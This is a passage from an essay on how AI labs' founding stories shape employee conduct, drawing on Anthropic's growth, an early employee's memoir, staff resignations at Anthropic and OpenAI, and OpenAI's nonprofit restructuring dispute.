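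Meyer, a management blogger, thinks Anthropic's culture has an effect that money cannot buy, and in *Mission as Management* cites what happened after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026. OpenAI's robotics lead resigned over her own company's deal with the Pentagon, a senior OpenAI researcher moved to Anthropic, and hundreds of employees at competing labs signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. These people changed their conduct, and some made considerable sacrifices, but they were reacting to something Anthropic had just done. That fits Schein's claim that people learn more from what leaders do than from what they say.

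#### What people give up

Even sacrifices can be hard to interpret as evidence of commitment. Before Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in October 2022, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that it was unclear whether the job offer depended on his answer. He said yes. Someone who saw only the pledge would have concluded that he was deeply committed, and he may well have been, but he also wanted the job.

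Anthropic now describes its donation program as optional. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company offers to match donations of up to 25 percent of an employee's equity grant. The share of employees who take part, broken down by the year they joined, would be better evidence of whether belief is declining than the culture interview. Anonymous surveys with the same questions at several labs would also help, as long as the employers did not run them.

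### From forty people to five thousand

When Vendrov started, about forty people worked on two floors of an office building in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reported 2,500 employees in February 2026, and Nolan reported more than 5,000 by November. If these counts are roughly right, at least half of the staff had been there for less than ten months. At most, about one in a hundred could have taken part in the Slack discussion about whether to release Claude in 2022.

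Nearly everyone at Anthropic, then, had no part in the founding or the decision to hold back Claude. In the early years a founder could correct the culture in person. The day after the company brought in a sushi chef for dinner, a co-founder wrote on Slack that the dinner set the wrong tone, because "We're not here to get rich and eat caviar." He would have preferred rice and beans. The company was small enough for everyone to see that a founder cared about this. Staff at a company of five thousand mostly have to learn it from a talk or from someone who remembers the dinner.

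Still, even when the company had forty people, it was less united than its reputation suggests. At lunch one day somebody told Vendrov's table, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk," meaning the risk of human extinction. A teammate replied that some of them were there because the technology was cool and they wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, they changed the subject.

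Growth seems to have made the problem worse. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Amodei may agree. In February 2026 he said on a podcast that everyone had faith that everyone else was working there "for the right reason", but by August a source had told Axios that he had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. He may have changed his mind as the share sale approached, or he may have been more worried all along than he wanted to say publicly.

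Newer employees may care just as much as long-serving ones, and they have less to lose by acting on their beliefs because they have fewer shares and have spent fewer years at the company. Long-serving employees know the founding story best but would usually lose the most by acting on it. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation embarrassed Anthropic more than any other, had worked there for four months.

### Turning the story on the company

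Employees have also judged their companies by the companies' own promises. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Leike compared what the company said with where it put its resources, much as Schein would have recommended. He asked his remaining colleagues to act with the seriousness their work deserved, which suggests he thought the official mission still meant something to them. He joined Anthropic later that month.

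Leike was unusually open in his criticism. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and had threatened to take already earned equity from those who refused. The company dropped the practice after it became public that month. Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left before then is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

In April 2025, when OpenAI was planning to end its nonprofit's control of the business, twelve former employees submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had relied on it to persuade people to work there. One of them, Todor Markov, who had since moved to Anthropic, called the Charter a "smoke screen" for attracting and keeping idealistic staff.

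The brief is among the better evidence that a founding story affected what people did, because its signatories said the story had influenced their choice of employer. People writing to a court have reason to stress how much they relied on a promise, but the signatories' account fits what Musk told Altman in 2015, that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent.

The same month, a group that included former employees published Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. The letter describes the founding as an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI development. It introduces that account with Altman's 2015 email to Musk proposing a nonprofit. In May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

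#### Jacob Coxon

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic late on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other employees to rethink their work.

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on his resignation, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners under pressure to race. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI", and of China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. By his account, the distrust of OpenAI's leaders that had been a reason to leave OpenAI in 2020 had become a reason to move faster.

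Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to say this, although he still had equity in OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who were still safety researchers at Anthropic, publicly supported his description, which Benton called "broadly accurate". So people who apparently agreed about the danger, the premise of Anthropic's story, reached opposite conclusions about whether to stay.

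Other resignations are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026 with a letter warning of "a whole series of interconnected crises". NE Herald's *'World in peril’: Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits* (2026) reports that commentators quickly suggested compromises on safety had driven him out. But that warning was about much more than AI, and colleagues who wanted to hold Anthropic to a commitment would have found little in it to use.

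### Do the stories bind leaders or reassure staff?

Telling a founding story arguably limits what leaders can do later. The labs compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom chose an employer partly for its mission. If a leader who has talked about safety for years abandons it, these researchers can use his own statements to criticize him, and they can leave for a competitor. OpenAI's retreat in May 2025 is the best example. Huamani reports that Amodei's essay on slowing the industry down was also a response to Coxon's resignation.

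The threat to leave has not been very effective, though. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, citing competition and the lack of regulation, and then doubled its staff by November. OpenAI kept growing after Leike and others left. Former employees supplied arguments about the nonprofit, but the attorneys general had the legal power to obstruct the restructuring. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a *Harvard Law Review* survey, describes how corporate governance came to focus on the balance of power among shareholders, boards and managers, a list that does not include employees.

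The opposite view, which Vendrov's memoir supports, is that the stories keep staff in their jobs. By November 2022 he had noticed Anthropic pursuing uses such as customer support to raise money for bigger models, and he did not see how its safety research would work on more powerful systems. But his colleagues were brilliant and the leaders responded well to criticism, so he set his doubts aside. In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy. He felt that the company was not doing what mattered, but he could not win any of the arguments, and he decided he needed to work harder and find better ones.

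He wrote the memoir nearly four years later, mostly from memory, and warns that emotional moments are overrepresented. Staying may also have been reasonable, because an employee who loses every argument should consider that he might be wrong. But the burden of proof was on the person with doubts, and the company kept building in the meantime. Leaders who listen may delay dissent more effectively than those who don't, since an employee who gets a thoughtful answer has less reason to quit or complain in public.

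An employee who left in 2026 described the reasoning to the *Post* more harshly. This person said that people at Anthropic imagine putting on capes and being the responsible ones, and because they are responsible, "it's responsible to acquire more power". If employees reason this way, the founding story cannot restrain anyone, because they would see each increase in the company's power as good for safety.

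The stories seem to reassure staff more often than they help staff hold leaders to account, partly because reassurance requires nothing from anyone. Holding leaders to a story takes somebody willing to leave or speak out, a promise specific enough that a breach would be clear, and usually an outside authority willing to act. The former OpenAI employees could point to the nonprofit's control, which could be verified, and ask a court and two attorneys general to protect it. Coxon had nothing comparable to cite at Anthropic, which had withdrawn its pledge to pause seven months before he resigned.
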